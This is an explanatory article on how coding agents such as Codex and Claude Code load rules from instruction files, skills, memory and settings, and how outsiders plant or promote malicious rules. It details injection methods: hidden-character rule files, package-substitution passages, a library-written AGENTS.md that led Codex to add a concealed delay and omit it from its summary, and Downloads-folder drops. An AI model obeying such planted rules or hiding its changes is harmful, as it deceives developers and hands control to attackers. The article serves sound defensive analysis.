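# Authenticating who may add or change the rules an AI agent follows at runtime

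## What rules does an agent load while it runs, and who writes them?

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that turns some of the model's text into actions, such as running a command, editing a file or fetching a web page. Coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, are a common type. They write and test programs for a developer.

A rule is any text or setting meant to govern what an agent does, whether it permits, forbids or orders something. The vendor supplies some rules with the product. Many others reach the agent only when it starts or in the middle of a task, from files and services that other people control, such as an employer's security team, the maintainer of a code repository, the user or the publisher of an add-on. A principal is any person, organisation or program that can hold authority and issue rules. The rule stack is the set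 of all rules in force for an agent at one moment. Anyone who can write to a place where an agent looks for rules can direct the agent, so whoever runs the agent has to establish who wrote each rule and whether that author had the right to write it.

### How the harness assembles the context

The harness is the software around the model. It gathers the model's input, runs its tools and stores its files. The context is the text the model receives before it produces its next output.

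*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex. The harness sends the context to the model, which returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the context and sends the longer text back. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one user request, until the model returns a final message. Codex does not rely on the server to store earlier requests, so it sends the accumulated conversation with every request to the model.

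Before its first call to the model, Codex combines text from several authors into one list. The list starts with a system message whose content is controlled by OpenAI's server, the definitions of the available tools, and the built-in instructions for the model. The next message describes the sandbox (the restricted environment in which the agent's shell commands run) and when to ask permission. The user's configuration may add another message of instructions. Codex then adds the text it has collected from instruction files, a note of the working directory and shell, and finally the user's request.

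One property that distinguishes the pieces is the message role, the label under which the harness passes text to the model. Bolin gives the order, from most weight to least, as system, developer, user and assistant, where the assistant role marks the model's own earlier output. OpenAI also has a tool role, at the bottom, for the results of tool calls. Anthropic's interface has no developer role and carries tool results in marked blocks. How far models respect these labels has to be tested, but one limit follows from the design alone. The harness's programmers decide which role to attach to text from a given file path or data field, so the role does not identify who wrote the text.

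A rule's scope is how far and how long it applies. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish three scopes: a single session, one project, and everything a user does on the machine. They describe each source of context by its content, role and scope, and used this description on twelve agent harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. With an automated tool, they confirmed 282 sources through which an attacker's text could gain a higher role or a wider scope, an average of more than twenty per harness. Vendors often leave such sources undocumented, and Li and colleagues propose that each vendor publish a manifest of them.

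### The places rules come from

The table lists the main sources of rules for Codex and Claude Code. The information on the roles of skills and saved memory comes from Li and colleagues, who examined Codex 0.120.0 and Claude Code 2.1.88, so later versions may differ. The rest comes from the vendors' documentation.

| Source | Who can write to it | When the harness loads it | Message role | Scope |
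|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in prompt | The vendor; in Codex also the user, by naming a replacement file | Start of session | System (Claude Code); separate instructions field (Codex) | Every session |
| Organisation's text (managed CLAUDE.md) | The company's administrators | Launch, ahead of other CLAUDE.md files | User | Everyone on the machine, all projects |
| Organisation's settings | The company's administrators | Launch; Claude Code also picks up most changes while running | None: the harness enforces them | The users or machines the company assigns |
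| User's own file (`~/.claude/CLAUDE.md`, `~/.codex/AGENTS.md`) | The user | Launch | User | All the user's projects |
| Repository files (AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md) | Anyone whose change enters the repository; any program that writes to the local copy | Launch; in Claude Code also when the agent works in a subdirectory | User | Project |
| Skills | The publisher; anyone who can write to a skills folder | Name and description at launch or on discovery, full text on use | Developer (Codex); user (Claude Code) | User or project, depending on the folder |
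| Tool descriptions | The harness's vendor; the operator of an external tool server | With each request | None: separate tools field | As long as the configuration lists the tool |
| Saved memory | The model; anyone who can edit the files | Launch | Developer (Codex); user (Claude Code) | All projects (Codex); one project (Claude Code) |
| Conversation | The user | As the user types | User | Session |

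OpenAI publishes Codex's built-in prompt and lets the user replace it with another file. Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's built-in prompt, but it documents a launch option that lets the user append text to it.

An organisation can also add its own text. For Claude Code, administrators place a CLAUDE.md file in a system directory, `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux, usually with the same tools they use to configure company laptops. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists coding standards, security policies and compliance requirements among the file's uses. A developer can tell Claude Code to skip other individual instruction files, but can skip this one only by starting a session with all CLAUDE.md loading switched off.

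Repository files have the most varied authorship because they are plain text files stored with the code, and any contributor whose change the maintainer accepts may have written part of them. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex searches from the top directory of the repository down to the directory where the user launched it. It takes at most one file from each directory, preferring AGENTS.override.md to AGENTS.md, and joins the texts so that the one closest to the launch directory comes last. Claude Code collects CLAUDE.md files from the launch directory and every directory above it. It also loads a CLAUDE.md file from a subdirectory once the agent reads or edits another file there, so the agent can pick up new rules partway through a task without anyone having decided to add them.

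The same file can direct several vendors' agents. *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (GitHub, 2025) announced that GitHub's agent reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, the equivalent file for Google's agent. Claude Code has read AGENTS.md directly since version 2.1.277, by default only where it finds no CLAUDE.md for the project. With that update, an AGENTS.md file that previously had no direct effect on Claude Code could become a source of rules without being edited. Agents also load the file under different roles. In the inventory by Li and colleagues, the repository's AGENTS.md enters the context under the user role in Codex, the developer role in OpenCode, and the system role in Cline, Goose and Kimi CLI, so a maintainer who adds a rule to the file cannot know how much priority a colleague's agent will give it.

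Instruction files can also import other files by naming their paths, up to four steps deep in Claude Code. If a project's file imports a file from outside the working directory, Claude Code asks the user for approval the first time, because another person may have committed the import. It generally loads imports in the user's own file without asking.

A skill is an installable folder of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a kind of task. The harness first gives the model only the skill's name and a short description, then adds the full text if the model chooses to use the skill. Seven of the twelve harnesses that Li and colleagues studied pass even the description under the highest role, though the skill's author may be a stranger who published it in a public registry. Tool descriptions raise the same problem. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context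 Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a server supplies both the tools and their descriptions, and can change its list of tools during a conversation.

Saved memory differs from the other sources because the model writes it. Claude Code keeps notes on the user's preferences, corrections and ongoing work. At the start of each conversation, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index, whichever is smaller. A note may be based on a user's remark or on something the model found in a file. The model labels the note with a type, and the harness adds the time of writing. These fields don't amount to provenance, which is a record of where a rule came from and who handled it.

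Instructions in the conversation come most directly from the user and last the shortest time. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, which may omit instructions that appeared nowhere else. Claude Code then rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so rules in that file survive.

Harnesses also load text that nobody intended as a rule. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code placed the five most recent commit messages (the notes programmers attach to their changes) under the system role, and that Gemini CLI included the names of project files. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

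### A company, its rules and an outsider

At a hypothetical company, developers use a coding agent on a shared repository. The security team has issued an organisation rule, O, that the agent must not upload anything to hosts outside an approved list. The repository's maintainer has written a rule, M, in the top-level AGENTS.md that lets the agent upload to ci.example, the server that builds and tests the company's code. That host is on the approved list, so M does not conflict with O. One developer has installed a third-party skill for preparing software releases. The project also depends on an outside software package containing another AGENTS.md, which falsely states that the security team has approved uploads to drop.example.

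The attacker is the outsider who published the package and runs drop.example, and who wants the company's source code or passwords sent there. They can write every file in the package, choose its file names, and put text on web pages or in bug reports that the agent may read. If the company's build runs the package's code, that code can also write to the project directory. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a library replaced AGENTS.md with its own version this way. The outsider cannot accept changes into the repository, log in as an employee, or write directly to the organisation's settings, the developers' home directories or the vendor's prompt. The agent may be able to write to some of those places, which gives the outsider a reason to try to direct it.

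The users, administrators and vendor are honest, as in the threat model of Li and colleagues. The skill's publisher is also honest and has no connection to the outsider, but nobody at the company gave the publisher any say over uploads.

Whether the planted file has any effect depends on the harness. If the developer starts Codex at the top of the repository, Codex never loads the file as an instruction file, because the package's directory is not on the search path. In a repository with AGENTS.md files and no CLAUDE.md, Claude Code loads it by default when the agent uses its file-reading tool to open another file in the same directory.

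### Text for the model and settings for the harness

The security team can write O as text or as a setting. As text, O is a sentence in the managed CLAUDE.md. Anthropic describes such files as "context, not enforced configuration" and doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them strictly. As a setting, O is a list of hosts, and the harness blocks its sandboxed commands from connecting to any other host, regardless of what the model outputs.

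OpenAI and Anthropic both let an administrator set a list of approved domains, but others can add to it unless the administrator locks it. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. Even when the approved domains are set as requirements, hosts that users add stay in effect unless the administrator turns on another option that allows only the administrator's list. In Claude Code, lists from different settings files normally combine, so a settings file in the repository could add a host to the organisation's list. Anthropic therefore provides a lock that limits the list to hosts from administrators' sources.

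A list of domains also only approximates O. It applies to all connections to a host, including downloads, and only to tools inside the sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers Codex's own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. The list would therefore not apply to an MCP tool that sends files to a web service. The text version of O does cover that tool, provided the model complies. The company has reason to keep both versions, but must then keep them consistent.

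Codex lets administrators combine a setting with rules written in prose. The setting requires an automatic reviewer for actions that need approval. Administrators can also write part of the reviewer's policy in prose, and what that prose covers is a matter of interpretation. OpenAI's sample policy treats uploads to unapproved file-sharing services as high risk.

A harness enforces a setting no matter who wrote it, so enforcing rules in code does not establish who wrote them. Claude Code reads permissions from a settings file in the repository, which a developer downloads with the rest of the code. It does not apply those permissions until the developer marks the folder as trusted. A developer can also create a lasting rule with one click. Choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" when Claude Code asks to run a command adds an entry to a local settings file.

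### Four questions about a rule

Authentication establishes who issued a rule. The planted AGENTS.md names the security team as its source, but anyone could have typed that name. The message role does not reveal the forgery, because Claude Code delivers text from the organisation, the user and the repository under the same user role. A file's location is better evidence, but its reliability depends on who can write there. On an ordinary Linux machine, writing to `/etc/claude-code/` requires administrator rights. Anthropic warns that under Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on a Windows computer, the user can write to that directory.

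Authorisation establishes whether the issuer had the right to issue the rule. If the maintainer changed M to permit uploads to any host, the repository's history would show who made the change, but the maintainer would still lack the authority to relax O. The release skill raises the same issue if its genuine, unaltered text includes an instruction to upload files somewhere new. Harnesses already decide some of these cases by where the rule is stored. Claude Code, for example, reads its settings key for organisation-wide instructions only in managed settings. If someone lacks access to the settings delivered from Anthropic's servers, Anthropic refers them to an Owner or Primary Owner of the organisation's account.

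Integrity concerns whether a rule arrives unaltered. An attacker can alter or remove rules, as when a package overwrites AGENTS.md, but so can routine processing. By default, Codex stops adding instruction files when their combined size reaches 32 kibibytes. It works down from the top of the repository, so the most local rules are the most likely to be left out. When a file from a subdirectory is too large, Claude Code gives the model only the beginning, with a note to read the rest. A prohibition near the end of such a file may never reach the model.

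A rule is fresh if it is still current. If the security team removes ci.example from the approved list, M becomes out of date, even though the maintainer wrote it with proper authority and nobody has altered it since. Codex reads AGENTS.md once per run, so a correction does not reach an agent that is already running, however quickly it is made. For requirements that administrators set online, Codex keeps a signed local copy with an expiry date and fetches a new one when the old one is no longer valid. If the fetch fails, Codex continues without those requirements. A developer with a poor connection can then run an agent without the enforced version of O, unless the company has also installed O on the machine itself.

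## How do outsiders get their own rules loaded?

The outsider in the example cannot log in as an employee or accept changes to the repository, but they can plant a file with the right name in a folder where a harness looks for rules. They can also use promotion, which means putting text in a place with little authority, such as a bug report, so that the agent or its harness carries it into a place the harness trusts more. Researchers have shown that both work on widely used products, and one security company found a planted file on a customer's computer.

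### Rule files copied from strangers

Good rule files take effort to write, so developers often copy them from public collections and other people's repositories. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes how an attacker can exploit this habit with an attack that Karliner's company, Pillar Security, calls the Rules File Backdoor. Pillar's researchers wrote a rule file for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The file appeared to offer advice on writing web pages, but it also contained instructions in invisible characters that models can read. When the researchers asked Cursor for a simple web page, the agent included a script from a site under the attacker's control and did not mention it in its reply. GitHub Copilot did the same.

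SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file* reports that the hidden text presented the script as a security measure and part of company policy. The planted AGENTS.md in the example contains the same kind of claim, that the security team has approved uploads to drop.example.

Cursor told Pillar Security in March 2025 that users were responsible for managing the risk, and kept to that position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub also answered that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On May 1, 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning helps reviewers notice such text, but an agent will still load a malicious rule written in ordinary letters.

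Pillar Security demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it works. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured a related attack in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*. The attacker publishes an otherwise useful rule file with an added passage that leads an agent to import the attacker's package in place of a popular one, such as the numerical library NumPy. The attacker's code then runs whenever someone runs the finished program. The researchers built ten harmless substitute packages and hosted them on a private copy of Python's package registry.

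An automated search produced the passage. A language model criticised each draft, proposed a new strategy and wrote new versions. The search kept the versions that most often led a simulated agent to mention the attacker's package. An attacker can run the whole search on their own computer, without access to the victim's agent.

The main experiments used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with five open-weight models and 981 programming tasks. The agents ran without asking for confirmation. They imported the attacker's package in an average of 79% of the tasks where they would normally have imported the genuine one. A standard hand-written injection succeeded in 15%, and the best earlier automated method in about 45%.

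In those experiments, the search used the same agent and model as the target. Wang and colleagues also took a passage developed on OpenHands with one open-weight model and tried it on commercial products. It succeeded in 31% to 59% of tasks in Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the package, and in 69% to 98% in Cursor. The rate was 19% on a set of 43 tasks that required changes across an existing repository, perhaps because the rule file made up a smaller part of what the model read. That set is small, but its tasks are the closest to the daily work of the developers in the example.

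The researchers also read Claude Code's full record for the 87 NumPy tasks. The attack succeeded in 27. In 22 of these, the model cited the planted rule as a policy and complied, and in three it identified the text as an attack but still complied. In another 33 tasks, the model wrote code that used the attacker's package and returned to NumPy only after the import failed because the package wasn't installed. So the model initially followed the rule in 60 of the 87 tasks. It refused out of suspicion in 16 and ignored the rule without comment in 11.

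Scanning rule files did not reliably catch injected text. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on 100 ordinary rule files and 100 altered copies. The detector that caught the most altered files still missed 20% of them and wrongly flagged 34% of the ordinary ones. Another missed 21% and wrongly flagged 11%. Prompt-injection detectors look for instructions in text that should contain none, but a rule file consists of instructions. A rule's wording also gives little evidence of whether its author was entitled to issue it.

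### Files written by a dependency or a website

An attacker can also plant a rule file without persuading anyone to copy it. The library in NVIDIA's test wrote an AGENTS.md file only when it detected Codex's environment, so a developer who built the project elsewhere would have seen nothing unusual. The user had asked Codex to change a greeting in a small program. The new file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay instead and to conceal it. Codex added the delay and wrote a comment asking AI summarisers not to mention it, and the summary of the proposed change omitted the delay.

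NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, since a malicious library can already run code in the build. The library could have changed the program directly, but by writing a rule instead, the attacker got the agent to present the change as its own work and describe it misleadingly. The company in the example lets the package run code during builds, but has never given the package's publisher authority over its agents' rules.

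OpenAI's argument does not cover an attacker who has no code running on the victim's machine. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 22, 2026) describes such a case. The firm's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, a package already known to be malicious. The instruction to install the package came from an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder, where the agent was running. The 13-kilobyte file resembled ordinary engineering guidelines, according to VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Near the end, it presented the installation as a way to set up tools before starting the user's task.

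Forever Security could not determine how the file had reached the folder, but it demonstrated one possible route. A web page can save a file to Downloads without a click or a request for permission, and the page's owner chooses the file's name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before running a downloaded program but not before an agent reads a text file, even though the agent may then run commands following the file's instructions.

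Forever Security ran the original file against Codex in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced the attack on Claude Code. Codex obeyed in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half, according to rulestack's *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. About half of the firm's customers had run a coding agent in a Downloads folder, but they may use agents more than most companies do, so this figure is weak evidence about companies in general. The firm sells monitoring for AI agents, so its post is also advertising, as the German trade site KIberblick notes in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

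When an agent follows a malicious AGENTS.md in its folder, it is working as designed and no programmer has made a coding error, so Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. Vendors can still change the design. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from folders where browsers save downloads, or ask the user first, as Claude Code already does for some imported files. Asking once per folder would help less, because the malicious file may arrive after the user has approved the folder.

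The case also weakens the example's assumption that the outsider cannot normally write to a developer's home directory. The Downloads folder is usually inside that directory, and a file could be put there just because the developer, or an agent controlling the developer's browser, visits the outsider's website.

### How text gains a higher role or a wider scope

Promotion exploits the way harnesses assign roles and scopes to text. Li and colleagues call it context privilege escalation, after the computer-security term for gaining rights that nobody granted. Suppose an attacker controls source *j*, which has message role *ρ*<sub>*j*</sub> and scope *σ*<sub>*j*</sub>, and the same or similar content then appears in source *k*. The text has gained a higher role if *ρ*<sub>*j*</sub> < *ρ*<sub>*k*</sub> and a wider scope if *σ*<sub>*j*</sub> < *σ*<sub>*k*</sub>, and one move can achieve both.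 Scopes widen from a session to a project to everything the user does.

Suppose the outsider files a bug report stating that the security team has approved uploads to drop.example. When a developer's agent reads the report, the harness passes it to the model as a tool result, in the lowest role, and the text is gone once the session ends. But if the model saves the statement in Codex's memory, the harness will load it under the developer role in later sessions, for all of that developer's projects. The statement then looks like an established fact about the company rather than a claim for the agent to assess.

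Li and colleagues found 16 attack vectors that achieve promotion. Seven exploit the range of places where harnesses look for context, including memory files, skill folders, file names and commit messages. Gemini CLI, for example, searches the folders below the one where the user starts it and loads the GEMINI.md files it finds. The researchers hid one deep in a repository among what looked like build output. In their scenario, the user had checked the obvious instruction files and run the agent in a sandbox. The hidden file led the model to save a rule with Gemini CLI's memory tool, which writes to the user's own instruction file outside the sandbox. The rule then applied to the user's other projects and would have remained even if the user deleted the repository.

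Attackers can exploit the tags that harnesses use to mark up text in two ways. Many harnesses separate pieces of context with plain-text tags, which an attacker can imitate to make text appear to come from another source. Cline, a coding agent for code editors, also searches the model's output for tags that request tool calls. In one test, the user warned the model that a bug report might contain injected instructions, and told it to print any it found instead of following them. The model did so, but Cline treated the printed text as a request to write two files. It wrote a rule file, which Cline loads under the system role, and changed Cline's own configuration to approve commands automatically. The model had followed the user's instructions, so the fault lay in the harness.

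The other seven vectors exploit how a harness chooses, replaces and processes its sources. One relies on Codex's preference for AGENTS.override.md over AGENTS.md. The researchers set up an automated reviewer, built on Codex, that could approve and merge pull requests (proposed changes to a repository). A contributor without merge rights submitted an override file along with code that had a serious security flaw. The reviewer loaded the contributor's file in place of the maintainer's, missed the flaw and approved the change. When the researchers submitted the same code without the override file, Codex reported the flaw. The contributor's rules took effect before anyone had accepted them into the repository because the reviewer worked on a copy that already contained the proposed change.

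An attacker can also use the agent to change its own settings. In autonomous mode, ten of the twelve harnesses let the agent edit their configuration files, which can set where the harness looks for rules and which commands need no approval. The other two, Claude Code and Aider, required the user's approval for these edits.

### What the 282 sources represent

Li and colleagues' tool identified 463 candidate sources in the harnesses' code, placed random strings in them, and checked which strings appeared in requests to the model, and under which role. It confirmed 282 sources, meaning that text from them reaches the model, not that each is a working attack. Text from 183 of them entered under the system role, the highest available.

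To test for promotion, the tool paired each source with those with a higher role or wider scope, which produced 1,761 possible paths. For each path, it placed an instruction in the lower source telling the agent to write a rule into the higher one. It then removed the original instruction, started a new session with an unrelated request, and checked whether the agent followed the rule. With GPT-5.5, the harness loaded the promoted rule on 1,315 paths and the model obeyed it on 1,034. In Codex, 80 of 127 paths worked with GPT-5.5. In Claude Code, 31 of 51 worked with Claude Opus 4.6.

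The promoted rules were harmless, such as adding a set phrase to a reply, and a model may follow such rules more readily than one telling it to reveal a password. But the instructions came from a simple template, and a skilled attacker could probably write more persuasive ones.

Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all twelve harnesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them. Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have since released versions intended to reduce the threat, but the researchers do not specify which vectors those versions block. They have also discussed loading fewer sources, which would prevent attacks through the sources removed, and filtering out text that attempts promotion. A filter would face the same difficulty as the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested.

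### How often agents plant harmful rules and act on them

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, tested harmful rules on personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep their own instruction, memory and skill files and reload them in later sessions. They also tested Codex and Claude Code. Their system uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to generate an ordinary user task, an attack, and the files and web pages that both require. It varies the intended harm and the method of persuasion, then checks the files and application records to determine whether the attack succeeded.

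The researchers divided an attack into two stages and tested each on separate cases. In planting cases, the agent's files start clean, and text in an email, web page or document is meant to get the agent to add a malicious rule or install a malicious skill. In acting cases, the malicious rule or skill is already in place, and the researchers test whether the agent carries out the harmful action during a later task. They built a benchmark of 330 cases from the successful attacks and ran it on seven harnesses with four models.

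The table gives attack success rates for five of the harnesses with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. SeClaw and ZeroClaw are assistants designed with security in mind. The instruction file is AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, and the memory file is MEMORY.md. Each percentage is based on 30 cases, so small differences mean little.

| Harness and model | Planting: instruction file | Planting: memory file | Planting: skill | Acting: instruction file | Acting: memory file | Acting: skill |
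|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 40% | 60% | 43% | 43% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 63% | 23% | 87% | 70% | 73% |
| ZeroClaw, GPT-5.4 | 0% | 7% | 47% | 23% | 23% | 30% |
| ZeroClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 20% | 33% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| SeClaw, GPT-5.4 | 7% | 10% | 0% | 20% | 3% | 3% |
| SeClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 10% | 0% | 23% | 20% | 3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 77% | not tested | 53% | 63% | not tested | 67% |
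| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | not tested | 10% | 13% | not tested | 30% |

The harness matters at least as much as the model. With GPT-5.4, outside text got a malicious rule into AGENTS.md in 70% of cases on OpenClaw and in none on ZeroClaw. But ZeroClaw installed malicious skills in 47% of cases with the same model, so protecting one kind of file doesn't necessarily protect another. SeClaw resisted most attacks of every kind, but averaged over the four models, it completed about half of the users' legitimate tasks, while OpenClaw completed about three quarters.

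The benchmark also includes 30 ordinary prompt injections, which try to cause harm in the same session without changing any stored file. These succeeded in 23% of cases on Codex and 17% on Claude Code, well below the rates for planting a rule in the instruction file. Planting a rule probably works more often because saving a sentence in a file looks harmless at the time. When the harness loads that sentence in a later session, the email or web page it came from is no longer in the context, so the model has less reason to be suspicious. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different attacks.

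All these rates are higher than an arbitrary attack would achieve, because the researchers kept a case only if the attack had already worked on a trial agent, which ran DeepSeek V4 Pro by default. After 1,500 attempts, 20% of the planting cases and 46% of the acting cases had qualified. The rates are therefore better for comparing harnesses and files than for predicting how often a company will be successfully attacked. Multiplying a planting rate by an acting rate also doesn't give the chance that a complete attack succeeds, because the rules an agent readily saves may not be the ones it readily obeys.

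### What a file's name and location establish

In nearly all these cases, the harness treated text as authoritative because of its file's name and location, which show only that some person or program was able to write there. The writer could be a contributor whose change nobody had accepted, a library running during a build, a website or the agent itself. Even a file the user deliberately installed may contain a passage by someone the user has never heard of, and a skill's publisher may change the skill after the user has reviewed it.

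Ordinary records of authorship may not show that a rule came from an outsider. A coding agent usually runs under the developer's account, so if it writes an outsider's rule into the developer's instruction file, the operating system attributes the change to the developer. The same happens if a build script that the developer starts writes the rule. Repository history is more informative, but it covers only committed changes, and the AGENTS.md in NVIDIA's test was a new file that nobody had committed.

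An agent running under a developer's ordinary account cannot change the text version of O, which is in the administrators' directory. The company cannot easily protect AGENTS.md or saved memory in the same way, because developers and their agents need to edit those files for their work.

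## Can the model itself tell who issued a rule?

A file's name and location don't establish who wrote a rule, but the model might be able to infer the author from the text. Vendors train their models to do something close to this, which is to give text in some message roles more weight than text in others. Researchers have tested how reliably models follow this ranking and how easily an outsider can make text pass for a message in a higher role.

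### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and user messages outrank the results of tool calls. They trained models on conflicting instructions to teach them to follow the higher-ranking one. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how one ranking covers both a user who tries to talk a model out of its safety rules and a web page containing instructions for an agent to ignore its user. Both attacks are attempts to override a source with more authority.

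OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, develops the idea into levels of authority. The October 27, 2025 version ranks root rules highest, and no message can override them. System rules, which only OpenAI can supply, rank second, followed by instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, as defaults that the model can set aside based on context alone. Tool results, the model's own earlier output, and quoted or untrusted text have no authority.

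The document also gives a procedure in which the model collects the instructions in the Model Spec itself and those in unquoted plain text in system, developer and user messages. Each instruction gets the authority of the section or message that contains it. The model then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Text without authority counts only as information unless a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it, as when a user tells the agent to follow the steps in a particular file.

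Under this procedure, the authority of the planted AGENTS.md depends on how it reaches the model. The sentence about drop.example has no authority if the agent opens the file with a tool, but it has the user's authority if a harness loads the file as an ordinary user message, even though the same outsider wrote it.

OpenAI's document on model behavior does not present a message's role as proof of who wrote it. The user role serves both for input from end users and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Developers can send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that the model never produced. When a developer uses the model through OpenAI's API, the model cannot determine whether there is a separate user. OpenAI adds that its production models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

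### How often models follow the ranking

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tests two parts of the hierarchy separately. The researchers, from the AI security company HiddenLayer, ran 32 model configurations on 2,323 scenarios containing a conflict. In some, the user asks for something the system message forbids. In the others, a tool result contains an instruction the user never gave, such as one that a simulated coding agent finds in a repository's README file. A model passes if it follows the higher-ranking requirement. On 365 control scenarios without a conflict, the models passed more than 96% on average.

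For the tool scenarios, the researchers also varied the system message, from no warning about tool results to a detailed warning about prompt injection. The table gives pass rates for eight of the configurations and the average for all 32. The third column covers all levels of warning.

| Model | System over user | User over tool result | Tool result, no warning | Tool result, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
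| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 93.0% | 84.2% | 99.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8% | 89.3% | 81.4% | 95.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 31.6% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

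A company can add a warning to its own rules to protect its agents, but whether this works depends heavily on the model. Grok 4.20 and Nova 2 Lite started with almost the same pass rate, but the detailed warning nearly tripled Grok's and barely changed Nova's.

The models also resisted some kinds of injected instructions better than others, passing on average 80% of the tool scenarios about revealing information but only 50% of those about the language, wording or layout of the reply. They may have learned to refuse requests that look dangerous, rather than to disregard any instruction that appears in a tool result. This distinction matters because planted rules need not look dangerous. McCauley and colleagues kept most of the injected requests harmless to avoid measuring safety training, but could not rule out some overlap.

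### Position, role and label

A system message comes first, carries the system role and usually reads like a policy, so a model that obeys it could be responding to any of the three. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated them with WhoWins, a benchmark of 1,080 short tasks, each with up to five conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising a field name. They kept the wording fixed and moved the instructions between the system message, a user message, a tool result and a saved memory note. They collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open-weight models and used code to determine which instruction each reply had followed.

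When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model. When the same lines arrived in separate messages, models followed the earlier one in only 23% to 63%. Codex joins its instruction files together, with the most local one last. If the preference for the first line in a message holds for whole files, which the researchers did not test, a model would tend to follow a rule in the repository's top-level file over a conflicting rule from a subdirectory.

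The models differed widely in how often they followed an operator's policy that came first, in the system message or, for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the developer message. When a later line from the user, a tool or memory conflicted with the policy, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of cases, Qwen 3.5 did so in 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models did so in 63% and 76%. Counting replies in which the model took no action lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages over developer messages and developer messages over user messages, which probably explains much of its lead, though the families also differ in chat format and in the software that ran them.

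In tasks that required a tool call or a new file, the policy took precedence less often in the real system or developer message than as the same labelled text in a user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points and appeared with every model. Laddha and colleagues suggest this may be because the chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, next to the policy. The drop did not occur in formatting tasks, which offered no such tools. Anyone who can write text can write the label that worked better than the role in these tasks.

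The study's instructions were mostly one line long, and the researchers tested no closed commercial models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how Claude Code or Codex behave with their usual models.

### Conflicts that the user never hears about

Laddha and colleagues found that models rarely mentioned the conflict when they followed one of two conflicting instructions. For every model, at most 2.92% of such replies contained wording that flagged the conflict or hedged about it.

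In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) found that agents also tend to stay silent about conflicts between saved memory and skills, which many systems load without ranking one above the other. In one of the 52 scenarios, the memory gives an old server address for deploying an application, while the skill requires a new one. Over 1,383 runs with three open-weight models, the agent did not consistently follow either source, and in 89% of runs it did not mention the contradiction. When it acted through a tool call, it almost never wrote any text with the call.

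Pandey also added an explicit rule that the skill takes absolute precedence. The two stronger models still failed to comply in 3% to 10% of runs, and the smallest model followed the skill less often on some kinds of conflict. If commercial agents behave similarly, a developer whose agent followed the planted sentence instead of rule O would probably see no sign of the conflict in the reply.

### More ranks than there are roles

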